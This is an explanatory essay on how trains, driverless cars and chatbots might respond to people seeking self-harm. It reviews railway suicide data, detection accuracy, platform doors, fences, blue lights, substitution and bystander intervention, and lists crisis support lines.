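# How AI systems should respond when people deliberately seek harm from them

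## What it means to seek harm from a machine

People who want to die or hurt themselves sometimes involve a machine in the attempt. A person might stand on a railway platform intending to step in front of a train, walk out in front of a driverless car, or ask a chatbot for help to die. In each case, an automated system may be able to detect what is happening. Its designers have to decide beforehand what it should look for and whether it should then stop, refuse, talk to the person, call somebody, or treat the person like anyone else.

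Anyone in the UK or Ireland who is struggling can call the emotional support charity Samaritans free at any hour on 116 123. Elsewhere, a national crisis line or the emergency services can help.

### Physical and conversational systems

A train or car physically causes the injury. The danger is close to the vehicle and usually lasts seconds. Sensors on the vehicle or platform show where a person is and how they are moving, but very little else. The useful responses are also physical: slowing down, stopping, keeping a door shut and alerting staff.

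A chatbot cannot physically injure anyone, so any harm comes through what the user later does. The chatbot can contribute by giving information that makes an attempt easier or by offering encouragement, for example by agreeing that death would be a relief. It can also provide company, which is harder to class as good or bad. A chatbot that answers at three in the morning may help a lonely person get through the night, but it may also take the place of a friend or a doctor who could do more. These exchanges can run for months, and the evidence of what the person intends comes in words, so a chatbot, unlike a braking system, can ask the person what they mean.

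A chatbot may also prevent less harm by refusing than a train does by stopping. Stopping short of someone ends that particular danger, at least for the moment, but declining a request may leave the danger as great as before because the chatbot was not its source.

A suicide attempt involving a train or a car can also harm other people. Some train drivers who witness a suicide develop post-traumatic stress, take sick leave or leave the profession, according to *Understanding, preventing and mitigating suicides on the rail network* (Robertson, Link and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's Department for Transport. An attempt on the road can endanger people in other vehicles. Families and friends bear the loss whatever the setting, but a private conversation with a chatbot puts no bystander in physical danger. An argument based on the safety of others is therefore much stronger for vehicles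 than for chatbots.

### Intent, self-harm, risk and accident

Suicidal intent is the wish to die by one's own act. Self-harm is deliberate injury to oneself, whether or not the person wishes to die. *Definitions*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes a suicide attempt as potentially injurious behaviour towards oneself "with an intent to die", even if it causes no injury. By this definition, a self-inflicted injury that requires intensive care is not a suicide attempt if the person did not intend to die. The Indian Health Service, a US federal health agency, counts a death from self-directed injury as suicide if there was "any intent to die", which includes people who were ambivalent about dying.

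People sometimes harm themselves without wanting to die. The *Self-Directed Violence Classification System*, a US scheme for sorting such cases, gives seeking help, regulating a bad mood, punishing others and receiving attention as examples of their purposes. Two people can therefore ask a chatbot for the same information about injury when one hopes to die and the other hopes to feel calmer. Both need care, but they may need different kinds.

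Risk-taking is different again, because the person accepts a danger for the sake of something else, such as a short cut or a thrill. For this reason, the Indian Health Service excludes parachuting, gambling, smoking and driving too fast from its definition of self-directed violence, although all of them can kill. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, makes a similar distinction in its annual release, *Rail safety* (2025). It defines a trespasser as someone who enters a prohibited area through "deliberate or risk-taking behaviour", and it counts suicides separately. "Deliberate" there describes the decision to go onto the railway, whatever the person hoped would happen next.

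A confused person does not grasp the danger at all, perhaps because of drink, dementia, psychosis or very young age. In an accident, such as a slip or a faint, nobody chose to face the danger.

These distinctions depend on a person's state of mind, but a sensor records only behaviour. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes a pedestrian who left the central reservation of an Arizona road in July 2022 and began to run towards a test car belonging to the driverless-car company Waymo. The test driver took over and braked to a stop, and the pedestrian stood in front of the car. Those movements fit a suicidal act, a prank, a drug-induced panic, a protest against driverless cars or an attempt to flag down help equally well. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account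 by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes how a Waymo car with nobody aboard struck a nine-year-old in January 2026. The child was crossing the road away from a junction near a Californian elementary school. Few people would suspect suicide there, because of the child's age, the time of day and the school, which are details of the setting rather than of the act of stepping into the road.

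Words convey more than movements, but they can also leave a person's intent unclear. "I don't want to be here any more" can express a wish to die, or it can be about a job, a marriage or a town. A user may be quoting a song, drafting a novel or repeating what a friend said an hour ago. Even a plain request for help to die may come from a person in acute crisis or from a terminally ill patient who wants to know what the law allows. It can also be unclear how close a person is to acting. The Indian Health Service separates thoughts and statements from preparation, which begins when a person does something more, such as giving belongings away. A question typed to a chatbot is only a statement, but getting the answer could be a step in preparing.

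A person's intent can also change while an AI system is still assessing it, so an assessment that was right may be wrong an hour later, whether the intent has grown or faded. Robertson and colleagues list "the transient nature of suicidal feelings" among the reasons why prevention measures are hard to evaluate.

Professionals with far more time than a braking system have the same trouble. CDC's *Self-Directed Violence Surveillance* (2011), which proposed common terms, described "considerable confusion" over how to define the whole field, and that confusion remains fifteen years later. US health officials track trends by searching hospital records with standard queries, one of which was labeled "suicide attempt". The Syndromic Surveillance Knowledge Repository's *Self Harm v1* (2026) describes a revised version of that query. It was renamed because most of its diagnostic codes do not specify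 whether the patient wished to die, even though the patients in those records had already reached a clinician who could have asked them.

### The scale of the problem

Britain's railways publish the fullest figures. *Public behaviour*, from the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), the industry's safety body, gives 236 suicides and suspected suicides for 2022/23, the lowest number in five years. RSSB's *Trespass and suicide* gives 274 for 2023/24. The Office of Rail and Road reports 293 on the mainline network in the year to March 2025, the highest since its series began in 2002. Another 27 people died by suicide on the London Underground that year, three more than the year before.

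The rise of almost a quarter in two years is less alarming than it looks, because it started from an unusually low year and the railway's share of all suicides has hardly changed. RSSB puts that share at around 4% and notes that estimated suicides by all means also rose. For comparison, the Office for National Statistics' *Suicides in England and Wales* records 6,162 suicides registered in those two nations in 2025, or 11.3 per 100,000 people, much the same rate as in 2024. In the European Union, railway suicides fell from 2,608 in 2014 to 2,357 in 2024, according to Eurostat figures in Global Railway Review's *Railway deaths in the EU fall in 2024*.

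Accidents kill far fewer people on the railway than suicide does. On the British mainline in 2024/25, 17 people died while trespassing, and 11 other passengers or members of the public died at level crossings, platform edges and elsewhere. Suicides and suspected suicides accounted for 293 of the 321 deaths outside the workforce, or 91%.

Suicide figures for roads are much weaker. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS, 2017) estimated that there were about 50 suicides a year on UK roads and thought the true number was probably higher, partly because no official body kept a record. It also said that road operators, unlike the railway, had yet to develop an approach to suicide prevention. Makers of driverless cars therefore have no tested road programme from that period to copy, and no good count of how often their vehicles might encounter suicide attempts. For chatbots,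 the nearest equivalent is companies' own estimates of how many users show signs of risk. These estimates count conversations or people, so they cannot be compared with counts of deaths.

### How to judge a detector

Any system that tries to identify people at risk will miss some of them and flag others who are in no danger. Four measures describe how well it performs, and the example of a shop's security gate shows how they relate to each other.

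Suppose 1,000 customers leave a shop through a gate that beeps at security tags, and ten of them have something they did not pay for. The base rate, the share of customers with unpaid goods, is 1%. The gate beeps at nine of those ten, so its sensitivity, the share of them it flags, is 90%. It also beeps at 45 of the other 990 because a cashier forgot to remove a tag, and each of those alarms is a false positive. The positive predictive value, the share of all alarms that are correct, is nine out of 54, or about 17%.

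In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The false positive rate in this formula is the share of honest customers who set off the gate, here 45 out of 990, or about 4.5%. In a shop where only one customer in 1,000 has unpaid goods, the same gate would catch nine of the ten such customers among 10,000, but it would also beep at about 454 honest people. The positive predictive value would fall to roughly 2%. The gate would be as accurate as before, but the guard would probably stop looking up when it beeped.

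The same arithmetic applies when a camera on a platform or a program that scans messages is looking for people at risk of suicide instead of unpaid goods. The base rate depends on whom the detector watches. About nine in ten people who died on the mainline railway in 2024/25 were suicides or suspected suicides, so an investigator who knows only that a member of the public has died there would usually be right to guess suicide. Suicide is far rarer among travellers. The network carried over 1.7 billion passenger journeys that year, nearly six million for each suicide. This is only a rough guide to how rare suicide is among the people a platform camera watches, since one traveller makes many journeys and some of those who died had not come to travel.

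The PACTS announcement credits the rail industry's programme and its partners with preventing 1,811 people from taking their own lives in 2016/17, but this count alone doesn't show how accurately they identified people at risk. Calculating the positive predictive value would require knowing how many of the 1,811 had suicidal intent, and calculating the sensitivity would also require the number of people at risk whom nobody approached.

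### Three views of what the machine should do

One view is that machines should protect everyone without trying to judge intent. It draws on means restriction, which prevents suicide by making a method harder to reach or less deadly for everyone. The clearest railway example is platform screen doors, barriers along a platform edge that open only when a train has stopped. Robertson and colleagues found strong evidence that such doors prevent suicides in underground stations, though they saw limited scope for them on Britain's open network. They also expected suicides, trespass deaths and level-crossing deaths to share some preventive measures despite their different motives. This overlap is the main argument for the view, because nobody has to tell suicidal, drunk and careless people apart if the same barrier protects them all. A car that brakes for any pedestrian follows this principle, and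 so does a chatbot that withholds certain information from every user. Such measures also burden everyone. Train operators already stop services when somebody is on the track, and RSSB puts the direct cost of trespass delays in 2024/25 at over £73 million.

A rival view holds that this leaves the person as unhappy as before, and that machines should look for people at risk and get them help. On the railway, its supporters favour smart surveillance, which uses cameras or sensors with software that partly interprets their output before alerting staff or triggering a response. This approach also relies on staff to intervene, and Network Rail's *Suicide prevention on the railway* reports that over 35,000 railway employees have been trained to do so. For chatbots, supporters favour programs that recognise signs of risk, followed by escalation, which means passing a concern from the machine to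 a human reviewer, a chosen contact, a parent or the emergency services. Robertson and colleagues found less evidence for this approach than for barriers. They found that training made staff more confident, which doesn't establish that it reduced deaths, and judged that AI-powered cameras had potential but needed more research.

People who put consent and privacy first object to chatbots monitoring users and reporting them. They argue that an adult with decision-making capacity (the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a choice) should be able to talk about death in private without a chatbot alerting anyone. They can hold this view without thinking that a chatbot should help a person die, and many would be content if it declined to help and the conversation stayed private. Their case is weakest when the user is a child or when the death would also harm others, such as a train driver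 or another motorist.

All of these people can agree that a car should brake for a pedestrian. They disagree about whether it should then drive on when the way is clear or whether somebody should be told. The answer depends heavily on whether a machine can detect intent early and accurately enough. If it could, one reason for treating everyone alike would no longer apply. If it cannot, the search for people at risk will produce mostly false positives. The answer also depends heavily on how often people who are blocked at one place or by one method turn to another, which is called substitution. The more people do this, the fewer lives means restriction saves.

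The case for escalation also depends on what it leads to. A call that brings a kind and competent person is easier to defend than one that brings armed police or leads the user never to speak openly to a chatbot again. Evidence could in principle show which outcomes escalation produces, but it could not settle how much weight a competent adult's refusal of help should carry, or whether a machine that cannot reliably detect suicidal intent should decide who is competent.

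## The view that machines should protect everyone without judging intent

People who favour means restriction point out that the most dangerous moments can be brief. Karolinska Institutet's *New research project to strengthen suicide prevention in rail transport* (2026), which announces a set of Swedish evaluations running to 2030, notes that suicidality can fluctuate sharply over a short period, so a measure that only delays someone can matter a great deal. On this view, a barrier only has to hold long enough for the wish to die to weaken or for somebody else to notice and step in.

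A barrier also works without anyone having to judge who is at risk. Rail and charity staff whom Robertson and colleagues interviewed said that some people show signs commonly associated with a suicide attempt, while others show no outward distress. Anyone watching for distress would miss the second group, but a platform screen door protects them too because it closes off the track to every passenger. It does not involve labelling passengers, keeping records on them, or sending police to the wrong person's home.

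The same doors also prevent accidents. Nordic Labour Journal's *Rail suicides* gives crowding as one reason Asian railways were the first to adopt platform barriers, since people in a packed station can accidentally push someone off the edge. Hong Kong's operator wanted them to keep cooled air in its stations. Supporters see these other uses as an advantage, because preventing accidents or saving energy can attract money that a suicide prevention scheme might not.

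### Vision Zero

Vision Zero, the road safety policy that Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997, offers a reason why a designer should have to protect even someone who intends the harm. *Accident or suicide* (Andersson and Sokolowski, 2022) describes the policy as the ethical standpoint that road traffic should kill nobody and leave nobody with a lifelong injury.

Tingvall and Haworth write in *Vision Zero* that the designers of the road system always bear ultimate responsibility for its safety. Road users must follow the rules, but if they fail to do so through lack of knowledge, acceptance or ability, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries. One of the proposed ethical rules is that "Life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society".

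According to the Swedish Transport Administration's *How dreams can become reality*, Claes Tingvall had met the opposite attitude after a car crashed into a concrete foundation. A regional director intended to put up another identical foundation, on the grounds that the driver was to blame and removing it would amount to admitting guilt. Tingvall was shocked that officials moralised about crashes and always looked for the cause in what the victim had done.

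Suicide fits this premise less easily than a driver's mistake does. A speeding driver does not want to crash and would want the designer to soften the impact, but a person with suicidal intent may want the outcome that the designer prevents. Since 2010, Sweden has reported road suicides, about 10% of road deaths, separately from accidents. But when the government relaunched Vision Zero in 2016, it required traffic safety work to address suicide too, according to the Swedish Transport Administration's *Suicide prevention*. Karolinska Institutet now describes Vision Zero as also covering suicide on the railways.

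Sweden has a practical reason for including suicide. The government wants to halve deaths across the transport system by 2030, and suicides account for 33% of those deaths, according to a project summary in Sweden's National Transport Library. If the number of suicides stayed the same, Sweden would have to prevent about three-quarters of all other transport deaths to reach the target.

Critics have called Vision Zero paternalistic even when it deals only with accidents, and the charge is stronger when the person understands the danger. Supporters can reply that if the wish to die often passes, the person who survives also has an interest in the barrier. They can add that a door or a fence is a mild form of paternalism, since no one has to be questioned, detained or reported.

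### Platform screen doors

The best-known evidence comes from Hong Kong, where one of two railway operators, the MTR, fitted platform screen doors in its 30 underground stations between 2002 and 2005 and left eight elevated stations open. The other, the KCR, fitted none in its 22 stations. *Evaluating the effectiveness of barrier installation for preventing railway suicides* (Law, Yip and colleagues, 2009) compared the five years before 2002 with the five years after it. Suicides across both networks fell from 51 to 22, according to the summary in *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Cox, Owens and colleagues, 2013). After adjustment for age and sex, the fall was 59.9%. Robertson and colleagues add that suicide rates in the general population rose by 27% over the same period.

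Law and Yip (2011), in *An economic evaluation of setting up physical barriers in railway stations*, later counted accidental falls as well. The totals for each network were:

| | 1997–2001 | 2003–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides, MTR (doors in 30 of 38 stations) | 38 | 7 |
| Suicides, KCR (no doors) | 13 | 15 |
| Accidental falls, MTR | 131 | 42 |
| Accidental falls, KCR | 22 | 27 |

A late report from the coroner afterwards raised the seven MTR suicides to eight, which makes little difference.

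If everyone the doors stopped had gone to the KCR instead, suicides there should have risen by about 31. They rose by two, well within ordinary variation. Any suicides that shifted to the MTR's own open stations would already be counted in its total. But the counts are small. By a rough calculation, they are compatible with a rise of up to about 12 on the KCR, so as many as two in five of the deaths prevented on the MTR could have happened there instead without being detected. The two networks also served different areas, and something other than the doors may have affected only one of them. Law, Yip and colleagues could not tell whether people had turned to another method, and thought it would be difficult or impossible to find out.

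Accidental falls dropped by about two-thirds on the MTR but rose slightly on the KCR. This is good evidence that one barrier can protect people whatever they intend, although the benefits were uneven. Law and Yip credited the doors with saving 881 years of healthy life over five years, of which 124 (14%) came from preventing accidental falls.

Studies elsewhere have found similar results. *The effectiveness of platform screen doors for the prevention of subway suicides* (2016) analysed ten years of monthly figures from 121 stations in the Seoul area and estimated that doors cut suicides by 89%, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 57% to 97%. Full-height doors eliminated suicides at the stations that had them, but half-height doors did not.

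Belur, Sherry and colleagues (2024) found the same difference in *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, a review of 51 studies, 26 of which tested an intervention. In one of those studies, suicides fell by 100% with full-height doors and by 60% to 79% with lower designs. However, full-height doors in Seoul cost 120% to 150% more to install than half-height ones, according to Robertson and colleagues, so an operator could fit half-height doors at two stations for the price of full-height doors at one. That would prevent more deaths in total if the two stations had similar numbers of suicides and few people went elsewhere.

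A basic weakness of this research is that 21 of the 26 intervention studies in the review were observational, so they did not assign stations at random. Belur and colleagues judged the studies too different to combine into a single estimate. Randomised trials would be hard to run, partly because researchers would have to withhold a measure that might save lives from the comparison stations. The case for doors is still stronger than the study designs alone suggest, because several cities recorded large reductions and it is obvious how a closed door keeps someone off a track.

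### Fences and level crossings

Fences also restrict access to the tracks, though less completely, and can extend beyond stations. *The effectiveness of installing trackside fencing in preventing railway suicides* (2023), by Clapperton and colleagues, compared suicides before and after fencing in the Australian state of Victoria. Robertson and colleagues give the number of sites as 36. Where the fence was long enough, suicides within a kilometre fell by 57%. Short fences had little effect, which the researchers attributed to their restricting access too little.

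Australian evidence on removing level crossings is at least as encouraging. Robertson and colleagues cite a comparison in which suicides within 500 metres of a crossing fell by 68% after it was removed. The rate was then 53% lower than at matched sites that kept their crossings, and suicides did not increase at nearby comparison sites.

Fences also deter people who have no wish to die. In a Finnish pilot, trespassing fell by 95% after fencing and by 91% after landscaping, such as trees and bushes, but by only 37% after prohibitive signs were installed. Robertson and colleagues caution that someone taking a short cut has different motives from someone attempting suicide, so the trespass figures may not apply to suicide attempts.

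It is unclear how much more Britain could gain. An Act of 1842 already obliges its railway companies to fence their lines, whereas many other countries have no such law. New fences in Britain would therefore often replace or extend existing ones, whereas a new fence in Victoria may have closed off open track. Robertson and colleagues found no British study of fencing outside stations. They found some evidence for fences between platforms in and around London, but the researchers who evaluated those fences did so early and warned that this could make the results unreliable.

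A Swedish study in the review by Belur and colleagues shows how hard it can be to prove that even a sensible barrier saves lives. Fencing at the ends of platforms reduced trespassing from 3.57 people a month to 0.36, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Collisions between trains and people fell from 1.11 a year to none, but this drop was not statistically significant, because collisions were already so rare that a period without any could have happened by chance.

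### Blue lights and rare events

Japanese railway companies tried a much cheaper measure, installing blue lamps on platforms in the hope that the colour would calm agitated people. Matsubayashi, Sawada and Ueda, in *Does the installation of blue lights on train platforms prevent suicide?* (2012), studied yearly suicide counts at one company's 71 stations between 2000 and 2010. They compared the change at the 11 stations that got the lights with the change at the other 60, and estimated that the lights had cut suicides by 84%.

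That would make the lights about as effective as screen doors. But the confidence interval ran from 14% to 97%, so the lights might have prevented anywhere from one in seven suicides to nearly all of them.

The interval is so wide because suicide at any one station is rare. The 71 stations averaged 0.16 suicides per station per year, or about one every six years. The installation dates imply that, by the end of the study, the 11 stations with the lights had a combined total of only about 17 years with them, during which one suicide occurred. Before the lights, those stations averaged 0.435 suicides each per year, a rate that would have produced about seven over the same 17 years. That is a fall of roughly 86%, but if two more people had died, the fall would have been 59%.

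The estimate also depends on whether that earlier rate was typical of those stations. The average rate for all 71 stations would give about three deaths in 17 years, and chance alone would produce one or none nearly a quarter of the time. Some stations have persistently higher rates than others, and the researchers' model allowed for that. It could not fully allow for a company installing lights in response to an unusually bad year. Such years tend to be followed by better ones even if nothing is done, an effect known as regression to the mean. The data hint at this problem, because six people had died by suicide at four stations earlier in the financial year in which the company installed lights there.

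Ichikawa, Inada and Kumeji (2014) raised a simpler objection in *Reconsidering the effects of blue-light installation for prevention of railway suicides*, that the lights can only work when they are on. They examined government records of 5,841 suicide attempts on Japanese railways over ten years and found that only 14% were in a station at night. Of the attempts in stations, 32% happened at night. Lights that prevented every night-time attempt would therefore reduce the total at a typical station by about a third. Unless the stations with lights were very unusual, the lights cannot account for a fall of 84%.

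The original team returned to the question in *Does the installation of blue lights on train platforms shift suicide to another station?* (2014). Using three more years of data and 14 stations with lights, they estimated that suicides fell by 74%, with an interval of 48% to 87%. They found no systematic rise at neighbouring stations. Ten suicides had occurred at stations after the lights were installed, nine of them during the day, when the lights were off. Matsubayashi and colleagues took this to mean that they had probably underestimated how well the lights worked after dark. They could not check whether night-time suicides fell more than daytime ones, because the company supplied dates and times only for deaths at stations with lights.

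Blue lights still have some supporters. *Rail-suicide prevention* (2016), a review of nine studies, listed them and screen doors among the measures with potential. *Pilot study of blue LED-lights in high risk environments* (2022), by Sweden's National Centre for Suicide Research and Prevention (NASP), reports an interim Belgian figure of a 54% fall. In its own test at two Stockholm stations, NASP found that fewer passengers stood in the lit areas. It suggested that the lights might work by making risky behaviour there easier to notice, which is a different effect from calming people. Because the mechanism was unclear, NASP recommended the lights only for places with a particular risk of suicide. After weighing the Japanese dispute, Belur and colleagues concluded that the lights had little or no effect.

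The results of a Danish pilot are also easy to over-read. *Efforts to prevent railway suicides in Denmark* describes how researchers reviewed past incidents at one station and then installed helpline signs, physical barriers and motion-sensitive lights. Nobody died by suicide there in the next 14 months, and callers to the national helpline mentioned the signs 14 times. Some of those callers were at high risk, so the signs may well have helped them. But the pilot could not establish a direct link between the measures and the absence of deaths, or show which measures mattered, because they were all installed together. At a station that averaged one suicide a year, 14 months without one would happen by chance about 30% of the time.

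### Vehicles and chatbots

Under this view, a driverless vehicle should brake for anyone in its path, and a chatbot should withhold information about suicide methods from everyone.

Few people oppose the braking rule, since a car that first tried to work out why a person was in the road would waste time and might be wrong. The rule depends on the car detecting the person and having room to stop, so it protects people less reliably than a closed door does.

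A rule against giving anyone information that would help with a suicide attempt is attractive because a chatbot usually cannot verify who is asking or why. Under this rule it does not have to, and a user who hides their distress gets the same protection as one who describes it. The rule covers only that information, so it gives a chatbot no reason to avoid the subject of suicide or to stop talking to a person who brings it up.

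Newspaper reporting in Vienna offers a closer precedent for withholding information than railway barriers do. Suicides on the city's underground had risen steeply while sensational reports of them were common. In mid-1987, Austrian specialists issued guidelines asking journalists to report suicide more carefully, a change that affected every reader alike. Cox and colleagues record nine suicides and ten attempts on the underground in the first half of that year, then two suicides and one attempt after the guidelines appeared. The numbers stayed low until the study ended in 1996.

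Regression to the mean could also explain part of that fall, since the guidelines were introduced when the numbers were at their peak, and Robertson and colleagues point out that the study had no control group. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because the numbers stayed low for a long time. But the guidelines were meant to reduce imitation by changing what a whole city read, whereas a chatbot answers one user in private. The Viennese result therefore supports careful public language about suicide more directly than it supports refusing an individual request.

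### Substitution

Means restriction saves lives unless everyone it stops later dies by suicide some other way. If a barrier stops ten people from dying at one place and three of them later die elsewhere, it has still saved seven.

The least favourable railway result comes from Sweden. Belur and colleagues describe a trial of fencing between the tracks at one of seven stations on a line. Suicides fell by 62.5% at that station but rose by 162% at the other six. The trial was small and the fencing was limited, so the fencing may not have caused the rise. Even so, the result is a reason to count deaths along the whole line, not just at the fenced station.

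Barriers on bridges provide more evidence. At one bridge covered by Cox and colleagues, suicides rose from 1.0 to 3.2 a year after the authorities removed a barrier, then fell to zero after they installed a better one. That would be hard to explain by coincidence, yet the number of similar deaths across the city did not change. In another city, a barrier ended suicides at one bridge, but an increase at other sites cancelled the gain. Several other barriers produced no such increase. Matsubayashi and colleagues cite a review by Pirkis and others that combined these results and found that suicides at nearby sites rose by 44% but the total fell by 28%.

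How someone is stopped may also matter. Robertson and colleagues cite British interviews with people who had attempted suicide on the railway. Some who had been physically restrained by other people later made an attempt elsewhere or considered another method. Interviewees said that force had made them feel more guilty and isolated. A closed door does not single anyone out, which may be one reason the Hong Kong study found so little substitution.

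None of the railway studies could follow individuals to see whether they later used another method. *Approaches and challenges in railway suicide prevention*, from the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), concludes from research on many methods that substitution is rare and that restricting one method can reduce suicide overall. The bridge results suggest that substitution may not be rare, but they support the weaker claim that it is usually incomplete, which is enough for means restriction to save lives.

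This test is harder for a chatbot's refusal to pass than for a screen door, because the door closes off the whole edge of a platform and the refusal closes off only one source of information among many. Even a small delay might help if the crisis is short, but a refusal may change very little if the person is determined and has days to plan.

### Cost and open track

The Hong Kong doors cost HK$2 billion, or about US$256 million. Counting only the effects on health, Law and Yip calculated that the doors cost US$77,900 for each year of healthy life gained. This was just above their US$74,700 limit for good value, which was three times Hong Kong's annual economic output per person. The figure fell to US$65,400 when they included lost fares and passengers' time. They left out the trauma to drivers and witnesses, as well as the energy savings that were the operator's reason for installing the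 doors. Including either would have made the doors look better value.

Budgets are limited, so such sums matter, even though a literal reading of Vision Zero's rule about life and health would make them irrelevant. Money spent on screen doors at a quiet station cannot also pay for a fence at a busier site or for psychiatric care, an objection that critics of Vision Zero have raised on both ethical and financial grounds. Sweden treats screen doors as too expensive to install everywhere, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Simple measures can prevent suicide*, and researchers there are looking for simpler barriers.

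Platform doors also do not suit open track. UQAM makes this point about Canada, where most railway suicides happen away from stations, so doors would prevent few of them even though they worked in Hong Kong. For Britain, Robertson and colleagues recommend considering doors when operators renovate or extend the network, starting with places where suicides cluster.

Software largely avoids both problems. Once a company has written a braking rule or a refusal, it can apply it to every car or conversation at little extra cost, including on quiet roads and in the middle of the night. Protection can still differ between companies, because one developer's rule does not bind the others.

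### People with legitimate needs

Screen doors barely inconvenience other passengers, who board through them as usual. A fence is more of a burden, because some people must walk further to cross the tracks. Withholding information can be a greater burden still, because some people need it for their work or to keep someone safe. A nurse may have to know which doses of a medicine are dangerous. A parent whose toddler has swallowed tablets needs to know immediately what to do, and a father worried about his teenage son may want to know what to lock away.

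A chatbot following a well-designed rule can meet many of these needs without judging anyone's intent. The toddler's parent needs a poisons service or an ambulance, and the worried father needs advice on safe storage. The chatbot can tell anyone how to get that help. Other cases are harder because a fact that a pharmacist needs for a safety check may also help someone plan an attempt. A chatbot that applies the same rule to everyone then has to refuse the pharmacist too.

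As supporters can point out, a pharmacist who is refused often loses only a minute or two, because professional references have the answer. But the more easily people can find a fact elsewhere, the less a chatbot protects them by withholding it. The rule protects people most when the information is hard to find or when the chatbot would make it clearer and more personal than other sources do, and those are also the cases where a refusal hinders the pharmacist most.

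## The view that machines should look for people at risk and get help

Supporters of active intervention want somebody to notice the people whom barriers and rules miss, and to get them help. Physical barriers protect people only where they have been built. Long stretches of Britain's railway track are exposed, and a conversation with a chatbot has no physical location where a barrier could go. A rule against giving out certain information doesn't help a user who never asks for any but writes every night that they cannot see a way forward.

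People who have considered or attempted suicide on the railway see merit in both approaches. For *Preventing suicides on the railways* (2025), Mackenzie, Marsh and colleagues asked them what the industry could do. Of the 159 who answered, 58 suggested barriers, doors or fences, though nine people thought these would be difficult or too expensive to provide. More or better staffing was suggested by 33, and 27 thought that little or nothing would work.

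### Why an approach can work

Many people in a suicidal crisis are ambivalent, so something small may determine whether they act. Mackenzie and colleagues asked people who had thought about suicide on the railway what had stopped them. Of 179 who replied, 76 had considered the effect on staff, passengers or witnesses, and 30 said the crisis had passed or they had wanted to live. Another 17 said somebody had intervened, and 10 said the place was not private enough or somebody was likely to step in.

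Intervention therefore stopped fewer people than concern for others did. But a person who can still worry about a train driver may also respond to a stranger who says hello. Everyone who answered the survey had survived, so it cannot show how often approaching someone fails.

*Intervening to prevent a suicide in a public place* (Owens, Derges and Abraham, 2019) examines what happens when someone approaches a stranger at risk of suicide. It is based on interviews with 12 people whom strangers had stopped and 21 people, including eight railway or highways workers, who had stopped a stranger. Together, they described 50 rescues.

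Few of the people in danger looked upset. Interveners remembered them as vacant or "zoned out", and survivors recalled feeling numb, cut off and even invisible. Both groups compared this state to being in a bubble. Interveners mostly noticed that the person seemed out of place. One man sensed immediately that a woman was in trouble, but his partner, walking beside him, noticed nothing until he started to help. He thought working as a bar manager had taught him to spot trouble.

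Most people who intervened began with a simple question, such as "Are you OK?", and often got an unhelpful answer. They kept the conversation going by giving their name, asking where the person lived or worked, or chatting about whatever came to mind. One survivor could answer only after a stranger had repeated the same questions several times. Survivors generally did not want to explain why they wished to die, and some could not have. They remembered the stranger's calmness and warmth better than what the stranger said, and said having somebody there had made it impossible to go ahead.

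The interveners also had to move the person somewhere safer and find help. One asked a woman whether she could ring anyone, and she said there was nobody. The intervener then asked if she had children. She mentioned two daughters and took out her phone to show a picture of her six grandchildren. After seeing it, she could no longer go through with her plan, and she agreed to contact one of her daughters.

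Because all 50 rescues succeeded, it is hard to tell from them why they worked. People who tried to help and failed may also have stayed calm and talked about the weather, in which case calmness and small talk would not explain the successes. It is still plausible that these things helped, because the survivors described how their state of mind changed as the stranger talked.

People do not always welcome being stopped during a suicide attempt. For *Experiences of receiving a bystander intervention during a suicide attempt*, Cliffe, Katsampa and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had received an intervention on the railway (21 according to the methods section, 28 according to the abstract) and read online discussions of suicide. Some interviewees felt better after a quiet chat about a holiday or the horses in a field. Others hid their distress or became more determined to die after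 someone intervened. Several objected to force or to a crowd gathering. An ex-boyfriend had dragged one interviewee across a platform, bruising both their arms.

Force is nevertheless common. Cliffe and colleagues cite railway records from New South Wales, Australia, in which 85% of bystander interventions were physical, and 77% of those involved heavy force such as tackling or restraint. Force is sometimes justified. A survivor whom Owens and colleagues interviewed doubted that talking would have worked if a passer-by had not pulled them back first. But people resort to force when they have no time left, so supporters of surveillance can argue that noticing someone earlier leaves time to talk.

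### The railway model

Britain's railway has built a programme around these steps. Network Rail, which owns most of the track, has worked with Samaritans since 2010. Samaritans says their main course, Managing Suicidal Contacts, teaches railway staff to look out for vulnerable people, start a conversation, get the person to safety and tell them about further support. More than 35,000 employees have had this kind of training. The government now requires publicly owned train operators to provide it regularly to frontline staff, according to Railway News' *UK Rail Suicide Prevention*.

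A separate course covers the effects of trauma on staff. *Understanding and preventing rail suicides in the UK* (Link, 2025) cites industry research in which staff who had witnessed a death were twice as likely as their colleagues to develop symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

The programme's Small Talk Saves Lives campaign also encourages passengers to speak to anyone they are worried about. Network Rail suggests asking whether the train is direct. Passengers who would rather not do this can tell a member of staff, or call 999 in an emergency. People who want help for themselves can text "Journey" to 85258, a free, confidential service that is open at all hours.

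According to figures that Cliffe and colleagues cite, 74% of people who had seen the campaign said afterwards that they would approach someone in distress. Doing so on a crowded platform is much harder than saying so, but *Intervening to prevent suicide at railway locations* (2022) summarises research suggesting that bystanders help more often than people fear, particularly when the danger is obvious. At a station it may not be obvious, because someone in a crisis can look blank or merely tired.

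Control rooms extend the programme to places with no staff nearby. When an operator sees something worrying on a camera or receives an automatic alert, they can contact the transport police, send somebody to the scene or ask signallers to caution train drivers. At some sites they can also talk to the person through a loudspeaker.

The last step is care, without which a person may return to the same situation. One person Cliffe and colleagues interviewed complained that crisis teams had helped only until the immediate danger passed. British Transport Police has tried to address this with a programme that brings mental health care into police work. Ten of the 1,156 people who entered it in 2014 later took their own lives, according to The Independent's *Railway suicides*.

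The ten deaths amount to about 865 per 100,000 people, compared with an annual rate of around 11 per 100,000 in the general population. The police had evidently found people at high risk. But without a similar group that received no such help, the figure cannot show whether the programme saved anyone.

### Confidence, interventions and deaths

The clearest benefit researchers have found from training is that staff become more confident. Staff who take the Samaritans course also rate it 4.89 out of 5 on average, according to Samaritans' *Suicide prevention training*. Neither result shows that they approach more people afterwards, or do it well.

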